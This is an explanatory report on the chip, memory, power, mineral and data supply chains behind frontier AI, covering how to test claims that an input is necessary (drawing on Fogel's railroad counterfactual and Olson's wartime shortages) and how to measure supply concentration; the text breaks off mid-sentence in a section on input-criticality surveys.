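# Which compute and data supply chains are necessary for frontier AI progress

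## What frontier AI is made from

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given date. Today these are large language models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They learn patterns from very large amounts of text and other data, and then answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Making one takes chips, memory, electricity, data and skilled people. Each input has a supply chain, the sequence of producers it passes through before an AI developer can use it. The longest is the chain for chips, which runs from quartz mines, through a few factories in East Asia that depend on one Dutch company's machines, to data centres that draw as much power as a city.

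Compute is the amount of calculation available or used. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. An AI accelerator is a chip that does many of these at once. Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are the main examples.

### From silicon to a powered data centre

Engineers at Nvidia or another designer first decide what an accelerator has to do, use software to turn that into a blueprint of the circuit, and simulate the blueprint to find errors. For a leading chip, this takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The engineers design the chip for one manufacturing process, following rules that the factory supplies, so a finished blueprint is hard to move to a rival's factory.

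The raw material for chips is silicon, which refiners extract from quartz and make extremely pure. Specialist firms grow it into crystals in furnaces, slice the crystals into wafers (thin discs, typically 300 mm across) and polish them. Contaminants cause defects, which reduce the yield (the share of chips without defects) and therefore the chip factory's profit. The factory also buys metals for wiring, gases, etching chemicals, and dopants, which change how silicon conducts electricity.

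Lithography, the printing of circuits with light, puts the pattern on the wafer. The factory coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and shines ultraviolet light at it through a photomask, a kind of stencil that carries one layer of the designer's blueprint. Developing the coating opens gaps in it. Etching removes the material under the gaps, and a wash removes the remaining coating. The factory then repeats the cycle with a new mask for the next layer. It builds the transistors first and the metal wiring above them, across the whole wafer at once, in hundreds of steps. The result is a logic wafer, a disc full of processors. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines for it. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources going into AI, reports that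 the factory for nearly all leading accelerators belongs to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

Those processors calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply them with data, so they use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM by stacking memory chips and connecting them vertically through the silicon. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one accelerator. TSMC's main packaging process for this, CoWoS, places the processor and its memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. In Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, six stacks surround one processor.

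High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has become the most expensive part of an AI chip. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the four leading US designers spent $22 billion on chip components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Newer chips carry more of it, with 288 gigabytes in Nvidia's B300 compared with 141 in the H200.

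After a final round of tests at extreme temperatures and voltages, the accelerators go onto circuit boards, the boards into servers, and the servers into racks the size of fridges. A single chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* estimates that cooling, networking and other overheads in the building roughly double the power needed per chip, so a one-gigawatt site can power about half a million chips. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that such a site costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, and that servers make up 60% of its total cost of ownership. Delivered chips can't be used until they are installed and connected to power, which has taken operators from a few weeks to a few months.

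### From experiment to finished model

Most of the compute used to develop a model goes to experiments. Researchers try changes to a model's structure, data or training method, drop most of them, and sometimes train whole models that they never release. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts the final training run at less than a quarter of research compute spending for OpenAI and for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. This stage also depends most on skilled people, and there are few of them. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's revenue in spring 2026 was roughly $14 million per employee, which implies a staff in the low thousands, given annualised revenue in the tens of billions of dollars.

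In the next stage, pre-training, the model works through a data set that amounts to a significant share of all the text on the internet, predicting each next piece of text and adjusting its internal numbers whenever it predicts badly. A recent frontier run takes around 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the largest on record, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second at its peak, so 100,000 of them running at 40% of peak would need about 72 days for a run of that size. Pre-training therefore needs large amounts of data and electricity, and it occupies a very large number of chips on a single job for weeks or months.

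In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. The developer needs problems with checkable answers, and specialists to write many of them. The model produces the rest of its training material by making attempts. *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 Epoch AI report commissioned by Google DeepMind, describes this as using compute to generate data, and argues partly for this reason that compute limits the pace of progress more than data does.

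Answering users with a trained model, which the industry calls inference, also uses compute. Ostrovsky's figure is about 10^14 calculations per reply, so a trillion replies use as much compute as one training run of 10^26 FLOP. Inference competes with research for the same chips. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two in 2025. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training compute that year and $2.7 billion on inference, out of total expenses of $9.7 billion. That left about $2.9 billion for salaries and everything else.

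### How progress is measured

The simplest measure is training compute, which has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 for frontier language models. Outsiders can estimate it from which chips were used and when, but it measures the effort put into training, not how good the resulting model is. Figures for the closed models of the past two years are also sparse.

Capability indices measure how well AI models perform. A single benchmark, or standard set of test questions, is useful only for a while, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) addresses this by using test results to estimate a capability score for each model and a difficulty score for each benchmark, all on the same scale. This allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmark. However, the units have no natural meaning,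 and a ten-point gain is hard to translate into anything a user would notice.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, uses a unit that people can picture. Its staff time skilled humans on software tasks, give the same tasks to a model, and fit a curve for the probability p that the model succeeds on a task that takes a human time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. With β = 1, the model succeeds one time in three on a task twice as long as its horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* estimates a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, or grown roughly sevenfold each year.

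That number needs to be interpreted carefully. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. METR has also been running out of tasks that the best models fail, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) mentions the growing difficulty of measurement in its full title. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) is more critical, arguing that benchmark tasks are tidy and that OpenAI's own data on real internal work show task lengths growing far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. The direction of progress is not in dispute, but its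 estimated speed depends a good deal on how it is measured, and so will any estimate of how much losing an input would slow it down.

### How compute and algorithms combine

Better methods let a developer reach the same capability with less compute; the field calls this algorithmic progress. The usual way to combine it with chips is to multiply:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

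Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that efficiency rose 22,000-fold over ten years, or about 2.7-fold a year. With physical compute growing fivefold a year, effective compute grows about 13-fold, and physical compute accounts for some 60% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. The direct comparisons in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggest a median efficiency gain closer to tenfold a year, which would reduce compute's share to about 40%. But the individual comparisons range from 2-fold to 400-fold, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable.

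Multiplying also ignores that the two factors probably depend on each other. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates a total gain of about 3,360-fold over the decade at the scale of 2023's large models, but perhaps only 20-fold for very small training runs of 10^16 FLOP. A developer with few chips would therefore have missed most of the decade's algorithmic progress as well. Nearly three quarters of the gain at large scale, measured in logarithms, came from the switch from older networks (LSTMs) to the transformer, whose advantage grows with compute.

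AI models now do part of the research, and they run on accelerators, which ties the factors together a second way. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, relays METR's finding from inside Anthropic that capabilities have lately advanced about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (the plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI doing AI research probably explains most of the speed-up.

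### The scale of the build-out

To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. A TPUv7 counts as 2.3 H100e. The conversion ignores differences in memory and networking, so it is a rough measure of useful capacity.

OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips (H100e) at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later, while its power capacity grew from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The largest data centre in September 2024 was xAI's Colossus 1, with 100,000 H100e. By November 2026 the largest was Colossus 2, with a planned capacity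 of about 1.1 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

The money comes mostly from a few large technology companies. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at $720–740 billion. The research firm TrendForce forecasts that capital spending by nine cloud companies, four of them Chinese, will exceed $1.5 trillion in 2027 (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*).

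| What is counted | Growth | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs | about 5× a year since 2020 | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's computing capacity | about 4× a year, 2023–2025 | Epoch AI |
| Capacity of the largest data centre | doubles every 7 months (3.3× a year) | Epoch AI |
| World AI computing capacity | 2.6× in the past year | Epoch AI |
| New capacity sold each quarter | 2.5× a year since 2024, down from about 6× in 2023 | Epoch AI |
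| Capital spending of the four US companies | up 84% in a year | Fitzgerald |

The top rows have grown faster than the lower ones because the leading developers have been taking a larger share of the world's chips. Their share can still grow. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of all AI compute at the end of 2025. But if the top two hold 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, they will hold about 80% within five years, and after that they can grow only as fast as chip production does.

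Forecasters care which inputs are necessary because their projections assume that all of them keep pace. *AI in 2030* extends the compute trend to training runs a thousand times larger than those of 2025, then works out how much of every other input those runs would need. Training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, but power demand grows only 2.2-fold because chips become more energy-efficient and runs get longer. At that rate, Epoch AI estimates that the largest single run in 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts; the biggest power plant in the United States has a capacity of about 7 gigawatts. Similar calculations have been made for chips, data and capital, and Hutcheson (2026) notes in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* that the largest developers' building plans already cost far more than their profits would cover. Epoch AI found no single compelling reason for any of these trends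 to break before 2030. If one did, progress would slow rather than stop, because even with flat spending the stock of chips would keep growing for years, each new generation would still be faster than the last, and researchers could keep training new models on existing machines.

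## Stating a claim of necessity so that it can be tested

"AI progress needs X" can be true and false of the same input. If every developer lost every accelerator for ten years, progress would all but stop. If they lost a tenth of them for a week, few people outside the companies would notice. Evidence can count for or against the claim only once its author has fixed five things:

1. The outcome: a measure of progress, and how much slowing counts. A shortage of chips reduces training compute at once, but may take a year to affect a capability index.
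2. Whose progress: one developer's, one country's, or that of the best model anywhere. If the leader's closest rival is three months behind and unharmed, ruining the leader sets the frontier back only about three months.
3. The size of the loss, as a share of the supply that those developers would otherwise have had.
4. Its duration, and how much warning they get.
5. The adjustments allowed, such as running down stocks, paying more, redesigning the product or taking the input away from other uses.

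Put together, they give a template:

*If [these developers] lost [this share] of [the input] for [this long], then [this measure] would end up more than [this far] behind where it would otherwise have been, even after [these adjustments].*

Months of delay are a convenient unit for the outcome. Suppose effective compute (chips multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms) normally grows by a factor g each year, and a loss leaves developers with a fraction s of what they would have had. Then

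delay in years = ln(1/s) / ln(g)

If g is about 13, as estimated earlier, halving effective compute delays a developer by a little over three months. If the stock of chips doesn't grow for a year while algorithms improve as usual, the developer ends up with a fifth of the expected compute and is delayed by between seven and eight months. The formula is crude, because algorithms would probably not improve as usual, but it turns a vague claim into a number that people can dispute.

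### Three inputs, each defined broadly and narrowly

Electricity as a whole is an easy case. *If all frontier developers lost all their electricity for six months, the best model would end up more than three months behind, whatever they did.* This is true because accelerators can't run without power, so the best model at the end of the six months would be the same as at the start.

If the claim says "all their electricity from gas" instead of "all their electricity", the answer depends on how much of the developers' power comes from gas and how soon other generators could supply the same sites, since accelerators run equally well on power from any source. Price matters much less than this delay, because a data centre costs far more to build than to run. With the building cost spread over five years, doubling the running cost adds only about a tenth to the total. A longer interruption does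 more damage but also gives developers more time to connect another source, so a tester has to work out which effect is larger over the stated period.

The broad claim for accelerators might be that *if all frontier developers received no new accelerators for two years, the best model would end up more than six months behind, even though their existing chips kept running.* Training compute normally grows 25-fold in two years. If it stopped growing, the formula gives a delay of about 15 months, so the claim passes unless developers can find a lot of compute elsewhere.

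The narrow claim concerns only Nvidia's accelerators, and whether it holds depends mostly on which adjustments it allows. If Google, Amazon and other designers could take over Nvidia's share of TSMC's production, the world might soon have nearly as much compute as before, though a developer whose software runs only on Nvidia's chips would be set back while it rewrote that software. Designing a new leading chip takes a year or longer, so other designers could offer only existing designs during a three-month loss but could introduce new ones during a two-year loss. The claim also has to specify that TSMC keeps working, because a stoppage there would remove rivals' chips as well and the test would no longer isolate the effect of losing Nvidia's.

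Memory in general is necessary, because a processor needs somewhere to store a model's numbers. But a designer who lost only high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could use ordinary memory and accept a slower chip. Suppose, for illustration, that this chip ran at a quarter of the speed. The world's AI computing capacity would then grow 1.4-fold in a year instead of 2.6-fold, and developers who kept their usual share of it would end the year just under three months behind. If the redesign itself took the whole year, no new capacity would arrive and they would be more than four months behind. If the threshold for necessity is a three-month delay, HBM is necessary only in the second case. Testing the claim therefore requires knowing how fast the fallback chip would be and how long it would take to design.

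### Necessary, binding, concentrated and costly

People often argue that an input is necessary by pointing to some other property of it. Four such properties cause most of the confusion.

An input is binding if more of it alone would raise output now. Whether it is necessary depends instead on the effect of losing a given amount of it. Suppose a site has power for 500,000 chips, but its owner has received only 400,000. Chips are binding and power is not, since extra power would add nothing. The site could lose a tenth of its power and still run every chip, but losing half would shut down 150,000 of them. Power is therefore necessary when the loss is one half but not when it is one tenth, even though it was not binding before either loss. Chips can also be binding without meeting the test for necessity. Losing 10,000 of the 400,000 would delay the owner by three or four days, according to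 the formula above.

Whether an input is physically part of the product is also a poor guide to whether it is necessary. Chipmakers cannot make the most advanced chips without ASML's lithography machines, even though no part of the machines ends up in a chip. A memory stack from a particular supplier is part of the finished accelerator, but two other companies make similar stacks, so that supplier may not be necessary.

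Concentration, which economists measure with indices, means that a few firms, places or countries supply most of an input. It makes a loss of supply more likely, or easier for an enemy to cause, but is a poor guide to how much the loss would hurt. In 1943 a handful of factories around the town of Schweinfurt held about half of Germany's capacity to make ball bearings. American bombers largely destroyed them, with almost no effect on German arms production. By contrast, electricity comes from very many power stations, but no data centre can run without it.

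Cost is also a poor guide to necessity. Running a data centre costs little compared with building it, but the running cost includes electricity, which the data centre can't operate without. Expensive inputs, meanwhile, can be unnecessary. American railroads had $8 billion of invested capital in 1890, according to *Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024). That was two thirds of a year's national product, yet one economic historian argued that the country could have managed almost as well without them.

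### Fogel's America without railroads

Robert Fogel's *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth* (1962) argued that historians had not shown railroads to be a necessary condition for American growth. Most historians in 1960 thought railroads had been indispensable. They had good evidence that cities grew where the lines ran, that output rose and fell with railroad construction, and that one canal after another closed. But a canal can close even when the railroad that replaces it saves the country little. If a wheat shipper earns nine cents a bushel by sending grain by boat, a railroad that saves him two cents raises his profit by 22%, so he and everyone like him will switch. The canal then closes, although the country as a whole has saved only about $3.3 million a year, a trivial share of a national product of $12 billion.

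Fogel therefore compared the real economy with the best one he could construct without railroads. His measure was the social saving, the extra cost of carrying the same goods between the same places by other means:

social saving = (cost per unit without railroads − cost per unit with them) × quantity carried with them

Fogel began with wheat, corn, beef and pork shipped from the Midwest to the East and South in 1890, when railroads were more efficient than ever before. If the only alternative had been horse-drawn wagons, which cost 25 cents per ton-mile against less than a cent by rail, the loss would have exceeded a third of national product. But all the big grain markets of the Midwest stood on navigable water, and freight charges were lower by boat than by rail. Boats were worse in other ways, and historians had treated these disadvantages as decisive because nobody had put a price on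 them until Fogel did.

| Cost of using boats instead of railroads, 1890 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Freight charges, compared with those actually paid | −38 |
| Cargo lost on the way | 6 |
| Moving cargo from one vessel to another | 16 |
| Larger stocks, to cover slow journeys and closed waterways | 48 |
| Wagons to cities away from the water | 20 |
| Public spending on waterways that the charges left out | 18 |
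| Social saving | 70 |

The entry for stocks is the cleverest because it puts a price on delay, which had seemed an unanswerable objection to canals. Boats might take a month longer, and the water routes closed for five months of the year, so eastern cities would have had to hold half a year's supplies in advance. That meant about $297 million of extra goods, at a modest cost of $18 million in forgone interest and $30 million in storage.

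The total came to less than 1% of national product. Fogel calculated that losing even a full 1% would have set the economy back by only about three months.

Fogel's 1964 book, *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, added the shorter journeys from farms to the grain markets, where railroads had replaced expensive wagons. He assumed that land more than 40 miles from navigable water would go out of use and counted its rent as lost. Donaldson and Hornbeck (2013), in a working paper with the same title, put his total for agriculture at 2.7% of national product. Fogel also used contour maps to find 5,000 miles of canals that would have been worth digging without railroads, and these would have recovered 30% of the loss on the shorter journeys. Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, a review of the method, reports Fogel's ceiling for all freight as 4.7% of national product.

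Fogel meant these figures as upper bounds. He made his imaginary economy ship the same goods along the same routes, although real farmers and merchants would have moved or changed what they produced. Leunig shows how large the overstatement can be. If demand falls in proportion as the price rises (an elasticity of −1), and the old technology costs r times as much as the new one, then

true loss to users / social saving = ln(r) / (r − 1)

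The true loss is 69% of the social saving when the old technology costs twice as much as the new one, and 26% when it costs ten times as much.

Other objections would raise Fogel's estimate. He assumed that boats could have carried far more freight at the same rates, which Donaldson and Hornbeck doubt. They estimated how railroads affected each county's access to markets and found that removing railroads would have reduced national product by 3.4% through agriculture alone, and that Fogel's extra canals would have recovered only 13% of that loss. They also noted that if all American farmland had become worthless, the loss would have been 5.35% of national product. Fogel's 2.7% is small relative to the whole economy, but it is half of the most that farmland could have lost. He never said in advance how large a loss would make railroads indispensable, so readers can disagree about whether his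 estimate shows that they were.

Hornbeck and Rotemberg make a more damaging criticism, that the social saving is not an upper bound on the loss. It counts the cost of replacing a service and assumes that nothing else of value disappears. In the manufacturing census, the average county's firms spent about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for every dollar of revenue. When such firms shrink because transport has become more expensive, the country loses a dollar of output for every 80 cents' worth of inputs it frees. They estimate that without railroads this effect would have lowered national productivity by 5.5% in 1890, on top of Fogel's 2.7%, with the population held fixed. If fewer immigrants had come, so that the population shrank until workers were as well off as before, they estimate that the loss would have been 27%. Lance Davis, in a review essay on Fogel's book, had thought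 it largely beyond question that Americans without railroads would have reached the income of 1 January 1890 by 31 March, which was the book's main conclusion. Hornbeck and Rotemberg's estimate of the loss is several times larger, mainly because it allows the rest of the economy to contract.

The same criticism applies to accelerators. Developers who lose them run fewer experiments and miss the methods those experiments would have produced. They also lose the research that AI models would have done on the missing chips. The damage can therefore exceed the price of replacement compute. Fogel's counterfactual also gave Americans decades to dig canals and settle near them. Losing the railroads overnight in 1890, after the country had built itself around them, would have done much more damage, and a sudden interruption to chip supplies is closer to that case.

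### Olson on wartime shortage

Fogel looked for other ways of producing a service. The economist Mancur Olson, in work published in 1962 and 1963, asked what happens when supplies shrink. He concluded that planners, who sorted goods into essentials and luxuries, should have sorted uses instead. Most goods have some uses that matter a great deal and many that hardly matter, so people facing a shortage first give up the uses they can most easily spare.

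Ball bearings were his example in an article on the choice of bombing targets. Every military vehicle contained them, so Allied analysts expected the raids on Schweinfurt to cripple German production. A column on VoxEU summarises Olson's explanation of why they failed. German manufacturers had been fitting ball bearings in many machines where plain bearings would do. They switched those machines to plain bearings and kept the ball bearings for the few uses that really required them. Meanwhile the government moved workers and equipment into new, scattered factories. The analysts had gone wrong by treating the economy as a recipe with fixed proportions, in which half the bearings means half the tanks. (The elasticity of substitution measures how far from the truth such a recipe is.)

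Food was a harder test for him. Before the Second World War, Britain imported more than three quarters of its wheat and flour and nearly two thirds of its calories. By 1942, German submarines and the demands of war had cut food imports to half their rate at the start of the war. Yet calories per person stayed about the same. Farmers grew more, people ate fewer luxuries, and the government never had to ration bread or potatoes during the war.

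Olson said that this works only if the economy is rich enough to have less important uses to give up and the loss is partial. Germany in 1943 met both conditions unusually well. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945) found that much of German industry was still working a single shift, with spare machinery and large stocks, so managers could replace much of what the bombs destroyed. The AI industry has less slack of this kind, since operators usually have new chips running within weeks or months of delivery.

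Oil was different because Germany had almost none of its own and had already used up its main substitute by building plants to make fuel from coal. In August 1944 it lost the Romanian oilfields while Allied bombers were attacking the plants, and by December its army was planning an offensive that depended on capturing Allied fuel. Harrison (2023), in *Economic Warfare*, points out that even here stocks and quick repairs delayed the effect, and that British investigators gave more of the credit to the bombing of the railways that distributed the fuel. For the German war economy as a whole, Harrison and Voth put the breaking point at the moment when civilians had nothing more to give up. Anyone relying on a test that ended in 1943 would have concluded that Germany could adapt to almost any shortage.

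Olson's argument also applies to compute. Final training runs take less than an eighth of OpenAI's compute, so in principle the company could make its largest run at least eight times bigger without buying a chip, by dropping everything else. In the two-year accelerator cut-off described above, that would shrink the delay from about 15 months to about five. But much of the dropped work would be experiments, which produce better algorithms. If algorithms also stopped improving for the two years, the delay would be back above 14 months. Over two years, most of a laboratory's experiments are not lesser uses of compute, so a forecaster has to check that a use really is less important before counting on it to absorb a shortage.

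## Mapping the chain and measuring its concentration

Once an analyst has stated which input might be lost, a dependency map can help work out what else would stop. Every product gets a node, arrows run from each input to the products that require it, and a label at each node records how its inputs combine. AND means the producer needs all of them, as an accelerator needs a processor, memory and packaging. OR means the producer can choose among them, as when memory can come from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. *Decentralized Supply Chain Formation* (2011) gives goods and producers separate nodes, so a reader can see both what a factory needs and which firms could sell it.

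The labels also determine the arithmetic. In *Impact of capacity volatility and input substitutability on supply chain resilience* (2026), required inputs limit a factory to the smallest of them, while the capacities of interchangeable suppliers add up. For accelerators that gives

output = min(processors, packaging, memory from A + memory from B + memory from C)

Suppose each month there are enough processors for 110 accelerators, the only packaging plant can finish 100, and three memory makers can supply enough memory for 70, 30 and 25.

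| What is lost | Calculation | Accelerators a month |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | min(110, 100, 125) | 100 |
| Memory maker C | min(110, 100, 100) | 100 |
| Memory maker A | min(110, 100, 55) | 55 |
| The packaging plant | min(110, 0, 125) | 0 |

Losing C does not reduce output, because the other two suppliers can make up the shortfall. Losing A reduces output by almost half, even though two alternatives remain. An OR on the map is therefore reassuring only if the other suppliers have spare capacity.

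*Modeling and Assessment of IoT Supply Chain Security Risks* (2020) also gives each node a probability of failure. If three memory makers each have an independent 5% chance of stopping in a given year, the chance that all three stop is one in 8,000. If a factory instead needs three different inputs, each from a single supplier with the same 5% risk, the chance of losing at least one is 14%. Independence is a strong assumption, because suppliers can share risks. SK Hynix and Samsung are both South Korean, and Japan's 2019 export controls on chip chemicals affected them both at once.

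A map like this shows dependencies at a single moment and treats machines the same way as chemicals. TSMC needs EUV lithography machines for every leading processor and can buy them only from ASML, so deleting ASML from the map sets output to zero. In practice, TSMC would keep using the machines it already owns until they needed parts or servicing from ASML, and it would lose the ability to expand long before it had to stop production. A factory that loses a chemical it uses every day can run only until its stocks are gone. The map is much more useful if each arrow also shows how long it would take for a loss of supply to affect production.

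### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Economists and competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of squared market shares. With shares in per cent, it ranges from almost 0 to 10,000 for a monopoly. Counting suppliers is a poor measure because it gives the same result for three firms with a third of the market each as for one firm with 98% and two with 1% each.

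Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts the largest maker of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at about 57% of the market. Shares of 22% and 21% for the other two reproduce his index:

57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174

Dividing 10,000 by the result gives the number of equal-sized firms that would be just as concentrated, here 2.4. American competition agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Akimitsu compiled the index for many layers of the AI industry as of July 2026:

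| Layer | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (top firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud services | 63% (top three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (top three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| HBM | 57% (top firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |
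| Leading-edge lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1.0 |

He squares only the shares of suppliers that his sources name and leaves out the small suppliers that his sources group together, so these values are minimums. The omission hardly matters for packaging, where the index would rise only from 8,100 to 8,200 if a single rival held all of the remaining 10%.

Akimitsu concludes that concentration rises towards the raw materials, while public debate about competition focuses mostly on the companies that make models. His claim about concentration is broadly right for the steps of making a chip but less true further upstream. Copper mining has a concentration index of 1,206, about the same as model use. He gives no index for electricity, where the difficulty is the wait for a grid connection rather than the number of sellers.

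### Where one market ends and another begins

A concentration index is a poor measure of vulnerability if buyers can easily switch to something outside the market it covers. Akimitsu accepts this but argues that his layers avoid the problem because he drew the boundary of each one where substitution is hard. He does not measure how easily buyers could switch in any of the chip layers, so the claim needs checking layer by layer.

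A narrow market definition is justified for lithography. Including older machines that use longer wavelengths of light would add Nikon and Canon to the market alongside ASML and lower the index. But a factory can make fairly advanced chips on those machines only by exposing a layer several times, which is slower and ruins more chips. The case for a narrow definition is less clear for packaging. The 90% figure is TSMC's share of CoWoS, its own packaging process, so the definition partly guarantees a high share. Intel and Samsung sell rival processes, and market share doesn't show whether a chip designer could switch to one of them in time.

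Akimitsu gives cobalt refining a concentration index of 6,241, but his own evidence shows that battery makers had a substitute and switched to it. Batteries with no cobalt in their cathodes grew from about 10% of the electric-vehicle market in 2020 to more than 55% in 2025.

The concentration index for frontier models depends mostly on what is counted. The figure of 1,150 comes from OpenRouter, a service that software developers use to send requests to many companies' models. Its paying users probably like to switch models, and the figure leaves out everyone who uses ChatGPT or Claude directly. Counting the frontier models that each developer released gives an index of about 490 for 2025. Counting them by the developer's country gives 5,539 for 2026, although that is based on only 23 models. Anyone who cites an index should therefore say whether they are worried about losing a firm or a country.

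### Minerals from the ground to the refinery

Akimitsu's most useful finding concerns minerals, most of which go into data centres' power supply, batteries and cooling. He calculated the index for known reserves and set it beside the indices for mining and refining:

| Mineral | Reserves | Mining | Refining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 745 | 1,206 | 2,584 |
| Graphite | 1,833 | 6,114 | 8,649 |
| Cobalt | 2,815 | 5,562 | 6,241 |
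| Rare earths | 3,394 | 5,054 | 8,100 |

In all four, the index rises at each step. He infers that people, not geology, created the concentration, so other countries could build alternatives. China holds 32% of the world's graphite reserves but processes 93% of the world's graphite. The refining figures for graphite, cobalt and rare earths are China's share squared and omit every other refiner, so the true values are somewhat higher, but the ordering does not change.

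However, only part of the concentration arises at the refinery. For graphite, 63% of the rise from reserves to refining has already happened at the mine, and for cobalt 80%. Copper and rare earths are the only minerals for which most of the rise comes after mining. Reserves of cobalt and rare earths are also already well above the threshold of 1,800, since the Democratic Republic of the Congo holds half the world's cobalt and China half its rare earths. Cobalt has a further weakness that can't be seen by measuring each of the three stages separately. Congo mines 73% of it and China refines 79%, so most of the world's supply needs both Congolese ore and Chinese refineries, and either country could interrupt it.

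Reserves also change with the price, because the term covers only ore that is worth mining at today's price. If a supply cut-off raises the price, reserves grow, but output rises slowly. According to Akimitsu, ten years or more usually pass between finding ore and first selling it, and building a mine takes four to five years even when the deposit is already known.

### A map of companies

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, November 2026) maps which companies depend on which, something a breakdown by layer or country doesn't show. For each of 36 developers of large models, and for each month since November 2022, the researchers' software searched Google for news of partnerships, investments and other deals. A language model extracted every relationship between two organisations from the pages it found. After filtering, the map has 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links,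 with a relationship counted again for each month in which documents report it. The researchers tried to verify 50 links by hand. They confirmed 45, found one with the wrong status, and could not check the other four.

Google has the most links, followed by Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. TSMC comes first when organisations are ranked by a score of how far up the chain they sit, which places suppliers above their customers. Other suppliers of chips and computing capacity come next, and government agencies and companies such as Uber are near the bottom. The best-connected tenth of companies have 80% of all links, and 86% of those concerning compute and hardware.

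Cen and colleagues also report an HHI, but they calculate it from shares of links instead of sales. For compute and hardware, the HHI is 540 on the usual scale, equivalent to about 18 companies of equal size, even though one firm does 90% of the advanced packaging. They say that revenue shares would probably give a higher figure.

The number of links a company has is an even worse guide to what would happen if it disappeared. In the compute network, Nvidia has links to 165 organisations outside its own cluster, Intel has 30 and TSMC has 27. By that count, losing Intel would do slightly more damage than losing TSMC, even though Nvidia itself depends on TSMC. The map can't correct this mistake because its links don't show whether a company needs all its suppliers or can substitute one for another. The map also relies on public, mostly English-language documents about model developers and their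 partners, so its coverage is weakest for obscure suppliers at the far end of the chain.

### Rating which inputs are critical

Analysts usually decide which inputs to treat as necessary (an AND) by asking people who know the industry. The best-documented example is *In and out of lockdown* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2021), which modelled how closing some British industries during the Covid-19 pandemic would affect the others. Standard models gave absurd results because they assumed either that every industry needs all its inputs in fixed proportions, so steelworks have to stop when restaurants close because steel companies buy canteen meals, or that inputs are freely interchangeable, so steelworks can replace iron with restaurant meals.

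They therefore commissioned a survey from the data company IHS Markit. Its analysts considered 55 industries and judged, for each input, whether production could continue if the input were unavailable for two months and the industry had no stocks. They scored an input 1 if it was critical, 0 if it was not, and 0.5 if it was important but not critical. The result was 477 critical inputs, 365 important ones and 2,338 that industries could do without for that long. Electricity and gas were critical to more industries than anything else. In the model, each industry's daily output was then

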